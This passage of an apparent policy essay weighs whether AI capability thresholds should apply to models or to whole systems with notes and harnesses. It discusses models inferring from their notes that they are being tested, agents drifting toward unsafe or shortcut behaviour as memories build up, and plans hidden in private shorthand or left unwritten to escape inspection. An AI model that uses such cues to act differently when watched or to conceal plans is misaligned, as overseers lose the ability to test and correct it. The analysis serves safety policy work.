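For Llama, the weaker model, keeping the lessons wiped out the gain. Qwen gained a good deal either way.

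Starting each step afresh, as in the Hanoi system, prevents old mistakes from spreading. *LEAD* (2026) finds that isolating steps is essential for reliable work on long puzzles, but that models still need some surrounding context to correct errors. Nobody has a general rule for how much context to keep.

### Knowing where it is running

A model can read a file to learn its name, the date, which company is running it and what it did yesterday. It can't learn what it did yesterday from its weights, however capable it is, so notes can determine whether it has this part of situational awareness.

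The model also has to recognize that the information is about itself. In an interview that thetranscriptdesk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, David Rein of METR recalls that models used to accidentally shut down the program they were running in while working on something else. Then one model looked at the list of running processes and worked out which one it was. Earlier models could presumably have read the same list, but they didn't identify themselves in it.

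Testers are unlikely to write in a model's notes that a test is under way, so the model has to infer this from clues. Notes might help because they let a model compare sessions. A model with months of notes could notice, for example, that an urgent request is identical to one from March. A long record of ordinary work would suggest real use, because it is hard to fake, and an empty file would suggest a test. Testers can weaken these clues by using copies of real notes. They can also add false information, so a model that trusts its notes may be easier to fool than one without any.

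A notebook can give a model facts it lacks and more material to reason from. It can't do the reasoning, but a tool might do some of it, such as a program that compares today's request with all the earlier ones.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Notes might let a model keep up a deception for weeks without making it more inclined to deceive. But there is direct evidence that stored experience can also change what an agent tends to do.

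*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that saved their experience of harmless tasks, for example in a simulated household. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that some began to rely on shortcuts that had previously coincided with success. A customer-service agent whose notes link refunds with high ratings might start offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one. In one experiment, the agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then suddenly collapsed.

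Notes on successful tasks are mostly examples of doing what the user asked, which may be why harmless notes make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In one sense the model's dispositions haven't changed, since the same weights would always have responded to such notes in this way. This is like Norman's personal view, in which the aid leaves its user unchanged. But people have to deal with the whole system, which is more likely to do harm with the notes than without them.

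Neither work shows that notes make a model deceptive. An agent that openly carries out a harmful request isn't pretending to be safe.

### In defense of thresholds on the model

A model needs some minimum unaided ability before notes and tools can help it. Rein's early models couldn't use a list of processes, and the small GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from notes on mathematics problems. By the voting formula, if a model picks the right move only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%. Developers can therefore safely ignore aids for any model below the minimum.

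A model may need very little ability to benefit from an aid. GPT-4.1 mini only had to make one move at a time, and Meyerson and colleagues found that some small models made about as few errors per move as more advanced ones. How much ability a model needs also depends on the aid. Llama gained nothing at household chores when it kept its lessons, but 25 points when it discarded them, about as much as Qwen did. A threshold low enough to be safe with every possible aid would cover nearly every model in use.

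Defenders of model-level thresholds can reply that testers can give the model the best harness available, as several of the current rules require, and still keep the threshold on the model. This works for aids that already exist, but a test can't include aids invented later, and a developer can't estimate their effect by looking at the weights. A test may also be too short to reveal some effects of the aids it does include. For example, an evaluation of 50 rounds would have missed the collapse at round 60.

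The defenders can also point out that people can read notes far more easily than weights. If a model keeps only its notes between sessions, a plan to behave well now and badly later has to be in them, unless the model works it out afresh each time. METR found in August 2026 that many agents had shared a written message board, which shows that such records can exist even when nobody has asked for them.

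Being able to inspect a model's notes is an advantage, but a limited one. Some harnesses store a model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and models may write in a private shorthand. A large system can also produce more notes than anyone has time to check. The false records in *MemDoctor* looked normal to the model that was asked to find the fault, and a person reading quickly might miss them too. A model trained to stop writing suspicious notes may learn to keep the same plans without writing them down.

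### What the remedies cost

Regulators and developers can allow for future aids by widening the safety margin. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it has an even chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error. In a test with a good harness, it averages one error per 200 steps, which gives it an even chance of finishing 138. If a later harness corrects nine in ten of the remaining errors, the model will have an even chance of finishing 1,386 steps and will be dangerous. A tenfold margin would put the threshold at 100 steps, which the model already exceeds in the first test.

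A safety margin also makes developers pay for safeguards on models that would never have become dangerous. They may delay or restrict useful products because of a harness that nobody ever builds. The right width for the margin is also hard to determine. A factor of ten is arbitrary, and the Hanoi system went from dozens of steps to a million. A margin wide enough to cover that gain would include almost every model, while on work that is hard to check, even a tenfold margin might be wider than necessary.

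Retesting when the harness changes avoids much of this guesswork, because testers measure the new aid's effect instead of predicting it. But a single run of ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and companies may change their harnesses every week. Rare failures cost even more to measure. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell apart two curves that differ at failure rates of around 0.01%.

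A rule that required retests only after significant changes could miss small changes with large effects. Changing whether Llama kept or discarded its lessons seems minor, but it doubled the model's success rate at household chores. Developers could instead run a short, cheap set of tasks after every change and repeat the full tests only if the scores jump. This would still miss harnesses built by other companies, which the developer may never see, and notes that build up while the harness stays the same.

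A threshold on the deployed system would cover the notes, the tools and what the system has access to. A company could stay below it by limiting how long notes last or what the tools can do. However, one model may be used in thousands of products, and many of the companies selling them don't know how to test for dangerous abilities. If the duty to test falls only on those companies, the developer has less reason to make the model itself safe. The cost of testing is easier to justify for a few systems with extensive access, such as an agent that manages a bank's servers, than for every shop with a chatbot.

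Retests, together with thresholds on the systems that have the most access, probably give the most protection for the effort against misuse and ordinary error. Retests are less useful against deception, because a system that can pretend may just produce another good result, with or without its notes. A wide margin has an advantage here because it requires safeguards before the model can pretend.
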